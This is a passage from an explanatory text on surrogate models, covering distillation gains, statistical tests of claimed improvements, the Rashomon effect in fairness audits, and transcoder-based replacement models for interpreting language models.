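The network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by a tenth. If these figures held for new halos, the formula would have the lower average error only if dense halos made up more than about a quarter of the cases.

Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about surrogates in general. The errors in the left-hand column were measured on the training data, which the network may have overfitted, so its lead could be smaller on new halos of ordinary density. The held-out halos were chosen for their high density, which made the test unusually hard because every correct answer was higher than any in the network's training data. The constants in the formula were refitted to the true densities, so the formula was based on those densities as well as on the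 network.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal in a car-racing simulator. They trained networks to drive by rewarding fast, centred driving, then searched for short programs that matched the networks' steering and acceleration. The program that controls acceleration switches between two simple control formulas and reads only two of the 29 sensors. The programs were slower on the two training tracks, averaging 1:01 and 2:38 per lap compared with 0:54 and 1:49 for the networks. On four unseen tracks, the programs completed every lap, while all the networks crashed.

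This looked like strong evidence for readable programs until Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated the experiment with a different reward. They suspected that the programs survived unfamiliar bends because they drove more slowly. The original reward was

β × speed along the track − sideways speed − speed × distance from the centre line,

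with β = 1. They set β to 0.5, which made speed less valuable relative to staying on course. Of 30 networks trained on one track, 13 learned to complete it, and 10 and 9 of these also completed its two unseen tracks. On the other training track only 4 of 15 networks succeeded, but all four completed both unseen tracks and averaged faster laps there than the programs. The networks were harder to train, and four is a small number. Even so, much of the students' original advantage apparently came from a reward that had taught the teachers to drive too fast.

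Sorted by the three claims, the results look like this:

| Study | Student | Beats its own class | Beats its teacher on similar data | Beats its teacher after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Decision tree | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Biehler and colleagues, fraud | Decision tree | Yes | No, but close | Not tested |
| Che and colleagues | Boosted trees | Unclear | Roughly equal | Not tested |
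| Furlanello and colleagues | Identical network | Usually | Usually | Not tested |
| Matin and colleagues | Network | Yes, on forces | Sometimes | Unclear |
| Cranmer and colleagues | Formula | Not tested | No, on training data | Yes |
| Verma and colleagues | Program | Yes | No | Yes, against the original teachers |

### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher by losing more of the teacher's error than of the true signal, as Li and Cai's formula shows for linear surrogates. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the gains from distillation, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

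**Soft targets carry more information than labels.** Liu and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "dog", to which the teacher might assign 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat and almost nothing for cow or car. The student can learn from these probabilities that this dog looks somewhat like a cat. Furlanello and colleagues tested how much such details matter. In one variant they kept only the teacher's confidence and used it to weight each labelled picture in training. In another they kept the probabilities but shuffled them among all classes except the teacher's top class, so that the 0.1 for cat might go to car. Averaged over the four DenseNets, ordinary distillation lowered the error rate by 0.99 points, shuffled probabilities by 0.38 and confidence weights by 0.11. Over half of the gain therefore depended on information about which classes resemble each other.

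A lender's problem has only two classes, so this part of the gain is unavailable, but the teacher's confidence can still help. In a two-class problem, predicting from census records who earns over $50,000, Biehler and colleagues improved their trees by two to three points on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms.

Matin and colleagues used a different kind of extra information. A quantum-mechanical calculation gives one total energy for a group of 55 to 250 atoms. Their teacher divides that total among the atoms to make its prediction, and they trained the student on these individual energies as well as the totals. This gave the student many more targets than the teacher had, without new quantum-mechanical calculations.

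**The student averages out noise.** Suppose a leaf of the lender's tree contains 40 past applicants, each of whom had a 10 per cent chance of default. On average four of them default, but chance will often make it two or six, so a tree trained on the labels could easily put the risk at 5 or 15 per cent. Now suppose the network's estimate for each applicant is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, with independent errors. The average of its 40 estimates is typically wrong by only 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. A tree that predicts this average is more accurate than both the network and the tree trained on the labels. This works only for errors that vary from one applicant to the next. If the network overestimates everyone in the leaf by 10 points, so will the tree.

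The arithmetic is sound, but none of the experiments above tested the mechanism by varying the amount of noise. Some of their gains must have another source, because students still surpassed their teachers on the aluminium data, where the energies and forces come from calculations and contain little of the random variation found in loan outcomes.

A simple model cannot overfit as much. A formula with seven constants has too few parameters to memorise thousands of dark matter halos. Verma and colleagues make the same argument about their programs, which drove more smoothly than the networks and tolerated more sensor noise. Simple models probably suit physics better than images, where decision trees lose more than they gain. Some simplified transformers, the networks behind most language models, also generalise worse than their originals.

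The benefit may also come from restricting the inputs and have little to do with readability. Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks to complete tasks on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 squares. A network that saw the whole grid scored almost zero on all five large versions. A network given only its own last action and the few observations available to a readable program kept a perfect score on four of them. A lender's network might likewise improve if it used only the seven or eight inputs that appear in the tree.

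**The teacher can label extra data.** Biehler and colleagues tested this on a data set of computing times, treating 98 per cent of the known outcomes as unknown. They trained a network on 3,866 labelled cases, used it to label 11,838 more, and grew a tree on both sets together. At depth 10, the extra cases reduced the tree's mean squared error by 69 per cent. At depth 4, they increased it slightly. Part of the gain probably came from a larger tree. Each leaf had to contain at least 40 cases, so the tree could have at most 96 leaves with the labelled cases alone and 392 with the additions, and a tree with several hundred leaves is hard to read.

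The result on their employer's data was weaker. Adding the network's estimates for solvent customers brought the depth-4 tree within 0.05 of the true loss on 31.8 per cent of defaulted contracts, up from 25.7 per cent. But the tree also made slightly more large errors, and its mean squared error did not change. One likely reason is that solvent customers differ from those who default, so the network had to label cases unlike any it had learned from.

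**The teacher makes a good student easier to find.** Readable models are often hard to train. A tree-growing algorithm fixes each split before it tries the next, and a small change to a driving program can turn a fast lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues found the network essential for finding a program that could complete a lap. Comparing a program's actions with the network's at each moment gives a much clearer signal than the total reward for the lap. In cosmology, the network divided the search into parts. If an unknown law combines two equations and each has a billion candidates, a direct search must consider 10¹⁸ pairs, but a network that has learned the two steps separately reduces this to two searches of a billion candidates each. This help explains how a student can beat similar models trained without a teacher, but it cannot by itself explain how a student beats the teacher.

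### How to test a claimed gain

The lender's tree made 130 errors on 1,000 past applications and its network made 150. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the analysts should compare the models case by case. McNemar's test, the standard method, ignores the applications on which both models were right or both were wrong, since these reveal nothing about which is better. That leaves the 40 on which only the tree was right and the 20 on which only the network was right. If the two models were equally accurate in the long run, each of these 60 applications would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

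χ² = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67,

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 such comparisons between equally good models. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.013. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the tree's advantage runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the tree is probably better, but perhaps by very little.

Treating the two error counts as if they came from separate groups of applicants would give a p-value of about 0.20 and miss the difference. Pairing helps most when the models rarely disagree, so high fidelity makes a small gain easier to confirm, even though it limits how large the gain can be. If the tree had won 100 cases and lost 80, its net gain would still have been 20, but χ² would have been 2.22 and the p-value about 0.14.

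Published studies seldom give the number of cases on which only one model was right, but that number cannot exceed the sum of the two models' errors, so readers can calculate a minimum for χ². Liu and colleagues tested their trees on 10,000 digits. At depth 10, the distilled tree made 1,345 errors and the better ordinary tree made 1,550, so χ² is at least 205²/2,895 = 14.5, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Furlanello and colleagues' largest gain with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 was 31 fewer errors on 10,000 pictures. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.3, so their error rates alone do not rule out chance.

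The p-value is valid only if the analysts chose the tree before they looked at the test cases. Suppose they had grown 20 trees, each no better than the network, and reported the best. If the 20 results were independent, there would be an almost 10 per cent chance that at least one tree appeared better with a p-value below 0.01. They should choose among trees on one set of applications and test the winner on another. The test also compares two particular trained models, and retraining from a different random start can change the gain considerably, as the second students on CIFAR-100 show.

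Even a valid test leaves several questions open for the lender:

- **Subgroups.** The tree might win 4 cases and lose 12 among self-employed applicants while winning 36 and losing 8 among everyone else. The totals would still be 40 and 20, and the overall p-value would be the same.
- **Costly errors.** McNemar's test counts all errors equally. Suppose that in all 60 disagreements the network would decline the applicant and the tree would approve. The tree then gains 40 good customers and 20 defaulters, and the lender loses money if a default costs more than twice what a good customer earns. The problem is worse when the costly cases are rare. A model that never raised an alert would be right on 99.93 per cent of the transactions in the fraud data, which is why Biehler and colleagues counted the money that each model saved.
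- **Later data.** The 1,000 loans describe past applicants, and the order of the two models can reverse when the population changes. Testing on the most recent loans, after training only on older ones, gives some warning of this.
- **A poorly tuned teacher.** A significant result shows that the tree beats this particular network. The racing networks lost to simple programs until someone changed one number in their reward. Before the lender credits the tree with the gain, its analysts should spend as much effort on tuning the network as they spent on the tree, and then repeat the comparison on applications that neither model has seen.

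## The Rashomon effect: what an audit of one model shows about another

Even if the lender's tree passes all of these tests, it is only one of many models that would pass them. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that a data set usually permits many models that are about equally accurate but explain the data differently. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun read Breiman's argument as a warning against drawing conclusions about the world from one model's explanation. The effect also matters for oversight because an auditor normally examines a single model, and another equally accurate model may treat the same people differently.

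### The set of good models

The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is close to the lowest in that class. If G is the class, g* its most accurate member and ε the margin, then

R(ε) = {g in G : error(g) ≤ error(g*) + ε}.

The margin is typically one to three percentage points. Marx and colleagues recommend making it wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in deployment, because a model that is slightly better on the training data may not be better there.

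The lender's tree errs on 13 per cent of applications and its network on 15 per cent. If G contains both kinds of model and the tree is its best member, the network belongs to the Rashomon set at a margin of two percentage points but not at a margin of one. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) propose a broader definition in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, under which two models belong to the same set if they perform similarly on every measure the developers care about. The lender could then require similar losses from defaults as well as similar error rates.

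Models in the Rashomon set can work very differently. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, cites a comparison on credit data from the scoring company FICO, in which a neural network had an AUC of 0.792 and a logistic regression 0.801. The logistic regression depended most on how much of their credit limits people were using, and shuffling that input raised its loss by 23 per cent. Boosted trees trained on the same data relied instead on an external risk score.

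### Why so many models do equally well

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes. With n cases and a class of flexibility d, the gap between a model's measured error and its true error is at most of the order of √(d/n), so the data cannot separate models whose true errors differ by less than that. Four times as many loans would halve this bound. Noise also leads developers to choose simpler classes to avoid overfitting, and a larger share of the models in simpler classes tends to be near the best.

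More data of the same kind does not remove the structural causes of the Rashomon effect. The training objective of a neural network has many separate low points, and two training runs can end in different ones. The data may also lack important information. If the lender doesn't record how secure an applicant's job is, one model may use age as a stand-in and another may use time at the current address. The lender would need to collect the missing information or make further assumptions to choose between the two models.

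Procedural causes are the developers' own methods, such as the random starting point, the decision to stop training early, or a limit on the model's size. Better algorithms or a broader model class can reduce this kind of multiplicity. Much of the difference between the lender's two models is procedural because the analysts deliberately kept the tree small, so the models may not converge even as more loans end. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity, distinguish choices that developers make for a known effect from those they make by convention or arbitrarily. A random seed is an arbitrary choice, and a lender would struggle to justify it to an applicant whose result depended on it.

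Parikh writes that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data, but this is true only if the margin also shrinks. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, analyse a case in which the true probabilities are known. The most accurate rule approves every applicant whose probability of repaying, p, is above 0.5. Reversing one of its decisions loses |2p − 1| correct decisions on average, or 0.04 when p = 0.52. Among 1,000 applicants, a margin of half a percentage point allows five fewer correct decisions, so the lender could reverse 125 decisions about applicants with p = 0.52 and stay within it. A great many models would therefore be acceptable even if the lender knew the risks completely.

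### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure the consequences for individuals in two ways. Both start from a baseline model g₀, the one that the developers would normally deploy:

discrepancy = the largest share of cases on which any single model in R(ε) disagrees with g₀

ambiguity = the share of cases on which at least one model in R(ε) disagrees with g₀.

Discrepancy is the largest share of results that could change if the lender switched models once. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result depends on the choice of model, and it is at least as large because different alternatives may affect different people. In a small example by Marx and colleagues, four linear classifiers each get 75 of 100 cases right. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. But at least one alternative disagrees with the baseline on each of the 100 cases, so the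 ambiguity is 100 per cent.

They also computed both measures on reoffending data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a commercial risk score. With a margin of one percentage point, switching to another linear model could change the predictions for over 17 per cent of people, and at least one alternative model would change the prediction for 44 per cent. The team searched the whole class of linear models with integer programming, so these results don't depend on which models they trained. The figures describe the training data, and a broader class of models could only raise them.

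The lender's tree and network disagree on 6 per cent of applicants, so if both models are within the margin, discrepancy and ambiguity are each at least 6 per cent.

Multiplicity can also affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to models that output probabilities. In its analysis of rearrest predictions, ambiguity was 39 per cent for African Americans, 49 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Hispanic people, so the prediction for nearly all the Hispanic people in the data depended on which of several good models the developers chose.

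### From a fair surrogate to a fair original

The tree is about as accurate as the network, and the two agree on 94 per cent of applicants. The tree also approves two groups of applicants at the same rate. An auditor who has read the tree may be tempted to conclude that the network does too, at least roughly. The difference between the groups' approval rates is the approval gap, and researchers call a gap of zero statistical parity.

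Equal accuracy gives almost no support to this conclusion. To close a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups of 500, the lender needs to reverse 50 decisions. If those applicants all have repayment probabilities between 0.48 and 0.52, this lowers expected accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Dai and colleagues found that they could remove such a gap completely on real data. Doing so lowered accuracy by less than half a point on data sets about German credit applicants and patients' health, and by slightly more than two points on census data about income.

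Agreement between the models does impose a limit. Call the groups A and B. Let u_A be the share of group A that only the network approves, and v_A the share that only the tree approves. The network's approval rate in group A is then higher than the tree's by u_A − v_A, and the models' disagreement rate in that group is d_A = u_A + v_A. With the same notation for group B,

network's gap − tree's gap = (u_A − v_A) − (u_B − v_B).

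The right-hand side is at most d_A + d_B in absolute value, so the two approval gaps differ by at most the sum of the disagreement rates in the two groups. They differ by exactly that much when, among the applicants on whom the network and the tree disagree, the network approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants divide into two groups of 500, and the models decide as follows:

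| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) | 10 points |
| Tree | 325 (65%) | 325 (65%) | 0 points |

Just 60 disagreements could produce these figures. In group A, the network approves 30 applicants whom the tree rejects, and the tree approves 5 whom the network rejects. In group B, the tree approves 25 whom the network rejects. The models disagree on 7 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B, so the gaps could have differed by as much as 12 points. The auditor's conclusion would be wrong even though every premise was true.

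The limit is weaker when one group is small. If group B were the lender's 100 new customers and all 60 disagreements were among them, the two models' gaps could differ by 60 points. An auditor who knows only the overall disagreement rate has to divide it by the smaller group's share of applicants to find the limit. With two equal groups, the models would need to agree on 99 per cent of applicants to guarantee that the network's gap was within two points of the tree's.

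The auditor will seldom need this calculation. Measuring the disagreement rates requires the network's decisions on applicants whose group is known, and the auditor can compute the network's approval gap directly from those decisions. Using the tree makes sense only if the lender reports the disagreement rates but withholds the decisions, and then the auditor has to trust the lender's figures.

The premise that the tree is fair also needs checking. With 500 applicants in each group and approval rates of 65 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is about six points either way, so a gap of zero in the sample doesn't establish equal rates among future applicants. The tree may also meet one standard of fairness and fail another. Some auditors would compare approval rates only among people who would repay. The same bound applies to that comparison, using the disagreement rates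 among those people, but the lender doesn't know which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The disagreements may also be deliberate. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a surrogate can agree closely with an unfair model while looking much fairer. An auditor who receives a surrogate from the lender should therefore ask for the network's own decisions before drawing any conclusion about the network.

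### Telling equally accurate models apart

Approval gaps don't reveal which inputs a model uses. A network could use an applicant's sex while the tree that imitates it relies on savings and income. Auditors often use explanation methods such as SHAP to identify these inputs, but the explanations can be wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to check them.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests AXE, a method the same group introduced in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). AXE scores an explanation by how well the inputs it ranks highest predict the model's output. Suppose an explanation names savings as the main reason for the network's decision on an applicant. AXE finds the other applicants with the most similar savings, ignoring everything else about them, and predicts that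 the network gave this applicant the same answer as most of them. The explanation's score is the share of applicants for whom such predictions are right. AXE uses only real cases, so it avoids the impossible combinations that Burger found when he added noise to census records.

Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to ten models that based their decisions on race or sex in ways that common explanation methods failed to reveal. The data concerned credit, reoffending and local crime rates. In all ten cases, AXE scored the explanation that named race or sex above the misleading ones. Two older measures, which alter the inputs and track how much the output changes, failed in three and seven of the ten cases respectively.

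These conditions favoured AXE. Each model relied on one input, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with one important input. A lender's network would combine dozens of inputs. AXE also measures whether an input predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If people with large savings nearly always have high incomes, an explanation that names income will score well even if the network ignores it.

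*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses a software engineering technique for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. Testers check whether the outputs for related inputs differ in the way they should. For example, if an explanation ranks savings above age, a change in savings should move the prediction more than an equal change in age, once both are on the same scale. Another of the paper's five relations compares two models. If their explanations name different inputs as most important, each model should be more sensitive to its own top input than the other model is.

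They trained 85 models on each of two data sets, California house prices and the quality of red wines, and kept those with a mean squared error within 15 per cent of the best. That left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines. They explained the predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a local linear surrogate around each case.

For houses, 6 per cent of cases violated the ranking test; for wines, 20 to 26 per cent did. Where two explanations named different top inputs, the models' behaviour did not match that difference in 66 to 76 per cent of comparisons. Different explanations are therefore weak evidence that two models work differently. LIME named the same top input for almost every model in each set, and Spieker and colleagues could not determine whether that input dominated or LIME had missed differences between the models. All the models that qualified were collections of trees,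 so the experiment did not compare a neural network with a readable surrogate.

Explanations may even vary between versions of one readable model. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, repeatedly trained logistic regressions and random forests on breast cancer and COMPAS data and grouped their SHAP explanations by similarity. The explanations often fell into several distinct groups, although all the models were accurate. The method probably exaggerates the differences, because it subtracts the average explanation and rescales each remainder to the same length before grouping. Explanations that varied smoothly in one direction would then form two opposite groups, however small the variation was.

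### A large set makes a simple model more likely

When a class contains many good models, an audit of one is harder to transfer to another, but the chance of finding a good readable model is higher. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) measures the size of a Rashomon set by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that fall within the margin. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good, and 500 of the 100,000 are readable. If the readable models are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. If only 100 models in the class were good, that chance would be 61 per cent.

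Readable models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result that assumes two conditions instead of randomness. The loss must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a readable model within some small distance δ of it. If the set contains 50 models that all lie more than 2δ apart, each has a different readable neighbour, and smoothness keeps that neighbour's loss close to the model's own. At least 50 readable models therefore do nearly as well.

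The second condition matters most, because it assumes that a readable model can closely imitate every good one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest training several very different kinds of model as an indirect check, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats as a rule of thumb. If the models all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simpler model is worth looking for.

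Their experiments give the idea some support. They enlarged the model class step by step on 52 data sets, for instance by allowing deeper trees. The lowest error fell at first and then levelled off, even on the training data, while the share of good models shrank.

Rudin makes this argument part of her case for interpretable models. It is most convincing where outcomes are noisy, as in lending, and the FICO comparison is consistent with it. It is weaker where the outcome follows a complicated rule with little noise. Among the 85 models that Spieker and colleagues trained on house prices, no linear model came within 15 per cent of the best model's error. The theorem is also only about whether a simple model exists, and finding one can still take a long computation. The lender has already found its tree, so the argument matters more to lenders who assume they need a network and have never looked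 for anything simpler.

### The duty to search for a fairer model

Legal scholars have also drawn conclusions about discrimination law from the existence of many good models. Under the disparate impact doctrine in United States law, a lender, landlord or employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. Dai and colleagues describe three steps in such a case. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice gives groups different approval rates. The company can then defend the practice as a business necessity, which for a model often means arguing that no fairer model would be as accurate. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business equally well.

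In earlier work with other colleagues, Emily Black, one of Dai's co-authors, argued that multiplicity weakens the defence at the second step. If many models are equally accurate and some are likely to be fairer, a company cannot claim that accuracy required the disparity unless it has looked for the fairer ones. On this reading, the company has a duty to search before deployment rather than leave the search to a plaintiff.

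Whether such a duty is worthwhile depends on how much a search can improve fairness. Dai and colleagues found that models chosen at random from the Rashomon set were much less fair than the fairest one, so a company that selects for accuracy alone is unlikely to find a fair model by luck. But on the German credit data, with a margin of two points, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would reduce the approval gap by about 46 per cent compared with the most accurate model. The same method achieved little on the health data unless they restricted the search to logistic regressions.

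These results probably overstate what a lender could achieve. Dai and colleagues count any list of decisions about the people in the data as a model, including lists that no usable rule would produce. Their most effective method also uses group membership to decide whose result to change, and legal scholars disagree about when that is lawful. Dai and colleagues cite other researchers who found that searching for a fairer model is computationally hard in general and that the results may not carry over to new cases.

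Enforcement is also uncertain. Executive Order 14281 made disparate impact cases a low priority for federal agencies, but Dai and colleagues argue that the written law has not changed and companies can still be liable.

By this reasoning, a tree that is as accurate as the network and has a smaller approval gap is a candidate for the less discriminatory alternative in the third step, and the lender already knows about it. The tree does not support the auditor's inference that the network is fair.

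### Audits that must survive a change of model

Replacing the network with the tree would change the model under audit, and so would retraining the network on new loans. A full audit can take several months, so the lender may want to make such a change before the auditor has finished. One earlier proposal would have forbidden any change in the model's answers on the auditor's test cases. But a set of cases large enough for this purpose almost determines the whole model, so the owner could not make a real update.

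In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) suggest that the owner tell the auditor which class of models it may switch to. The auditor uses the current model's decisions to estimate its approval gap, then identifies the models in the new class that have the same gap, within a tolerance. The owner can switch to any of these models without altering the property the auditor checked.

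The number of cases the auditor needs grows with the variety of ways the models in the new class can treat the groups. It also grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases. If the class has unlimited flexibility, no number of cases is enough.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a logistic regression with a random forest or a small neural network. With 1,000 cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student performance data. Both errors exceed their half-point tolerance. The method also preserves only the property the auditor measures. A replacement with the same approval gap may be less accurate or decline different people, and if the original gap was unfair, the replacement's will be too.

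Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, examine how slight changes in the data affect the Rashomon set. If K of n training cases change, each model's error rate moves by at most K/n, and so does the lowest error rate. A model within ε of the lowest error rate before the change is therefore within ε + 2K/n of it afterwards. For a lender that replaces 20 of 1,000 loans, this adds four percentage points to the margin, which is more than most developers would allow for ε itself. In experiments, the sets stayed nearly the same when 2 per cent of the cases changed, and over 80 per cent of the models remained when 6 per cent changed. A model can stay in the set and still treat a group unfairly, so this stability doesn't show that an earlier fairness audit still holds on new data.

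Hsu and colleagues also found that having a varied set of models helps defend against attacks but harms privacy. An applicant who learns the tree's savings threshold could move enough money into the account for a day to meet it. A lender that notices this can switch to another accurate model that relies on different inputs. In tests on small decision trees, inputs altered to fool the most accurate tree were less effective against trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's predictions.

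The owner creates a privacy risk by disclosing several models, for example to a regulator, because each one gives an attacker more information about the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 cases, released up to 200 trees from a set, and ran a program that tries to reconstruct the cases. The reconstruction became more accurate as they released more trees, and it improved faster when the trees differed more from one another. A lender's thousands of records would probably be harder to recover than 100 cases.

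## Interpretable replacement models for language models

The lender's analysts compare only the final outputs of the tree and the network, so nothing in the tree has to correspond to anything inside the network. Researchers who study language models usually want to know about the intermediate steps too, so they build surrogates, called replacement models, that imitate a network piece by piece.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. In each layer, attention first updates these lists with information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) updates each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The MLPs are especially hard to interpret because a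 single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

### How a transcoder imitates a layer

A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It receives the same input and learns to predict the same output, but it has far more units than the MLP, and only a few of them are active at a time. Researchers call these units features. If x is the MLP's input and y is its output, the transcoder computes

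a = σ(W₁x), ŷ = W₂a,

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, σ sets weak signals to zero, and each entry of a is the strength of one feature. Training minimises

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features).

This has the same form as the objective for distilling a tree, and it also leaves out the true answer, here the next token. After training, people label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

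In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders' features were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as those of sparse autoencoders, an older tool that describes the activity at one point in a network but not what a layer does with it.

Similar features often appear in several consecutive layers, which makes the description long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. The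 team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the small model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, while the largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

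### Full and local replacement models

To build a full replacement model, researchers swap every MLP for the transcoder's reconstruction and leave the attention stages unchanged. The result can process any prompt without the original's MLPs. However, an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so the transcoder soon receives inputs unlike those in its training data. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each swap independently left the top prediction unchanged 96 per cent of the time, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only 50 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁷). Real errors are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how small errors can add up.

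A local replacement model avoids this problem by covering a single prompt. The researchers first run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors by which it rescales its numbers. They copy both into the replacement. At each layer they also add an error correction, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's:

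ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y.

The local replacement model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder with random weights would also match exactly, but with larger corrections.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input in the local model is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can draw these contributions as a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter, and these feed one that promotes "DAG". Whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct appears as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The full graph can have millions of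 connections, so the team prunes it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

### Why reported agreement differs so much

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest full replacement of the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on 50 per cent of test prompts. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7 per cent for a replacement of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model. Most of this difference probably comes from how the two replacements were tested.

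| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Cross-layer | Separate for each layer |
| Prompts | Varied text like the training data | 150 prompts from three sets of templates |
| Token tested | Original right, but under 80% confident | First token after a fixed opening |
| Same top prediction | 50% | 98.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence because they considered such predictions boring. For the remaining tokens, a small error can more easily change the top prediction. They also kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly. Every mismatch was therefore a mistake by the replacement, so the test could not have shown that the replacement was more accurate than the original.

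Mao and colleagues studied AI agents that store facts about their users. These agents extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, update, delete or keep an entry in memory, and later answer questions from what they have stored. The team tested 50 prompts for each of these three operations. Every prompt ended with the beginning of a structured answer, and the memory decision allowed only four answers. The replacement model matched the original on 148 of the 150 prompts.

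The model's small size does not explain the high figure, because the version with 14 billion parameters also scored 98.7 per cent, and the two in between scored 97.3. The type of transcoder does not explain it either, since Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders matched the original model less often than cross-layer ones. Mao and colleagues do not say whether their test copied the original's attention patterns or added error corrections. If it did both, near-perfect agreement would have been automatic.

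Even if the two models really agreed on 98.7 per cent of tokens, they would not be interchangeable. If each token matched independently with that probability, a 200-token answer would be identical only about 7 per cent of the time. The answers that differed might be just as good, but someone would have to test them.

### Equal outputs by different steps

A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the original's outputs by the same internal steps. High agreement does not guarantee this, as a very small network can show. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either +1 or −1. Its output should be 1 if x₁ differs from x₂ and x₃ differs from x₄, and 0 otherwise. Writing ReLU for the operation that turns negative numbers into zero, the network first compares the inputs within each pair,

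u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1),

u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄ − 1), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃ − 1),

and then combines the results:

output = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1).

Another network can do the same job in one step, by recognising each of the four input patterns for which the answer is 1:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 3) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − 3) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + x₃ − x₄ − 3) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃ + x₄ − 3).

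The two networks agree on all 16 possible inputs, so fidelity is 100 per cent, but an intervention can reveal a difference between them. Both give 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1). If a researcher sets u₁ to zero, the two-step network's output falls to 0. The one-step network has no u₁, so a description based on it would predict no change. The networks can also differ on inputs outside the original range, such as (2, −1, 1, 1), where the two-step network gives 1 and the one-step network gives 0.

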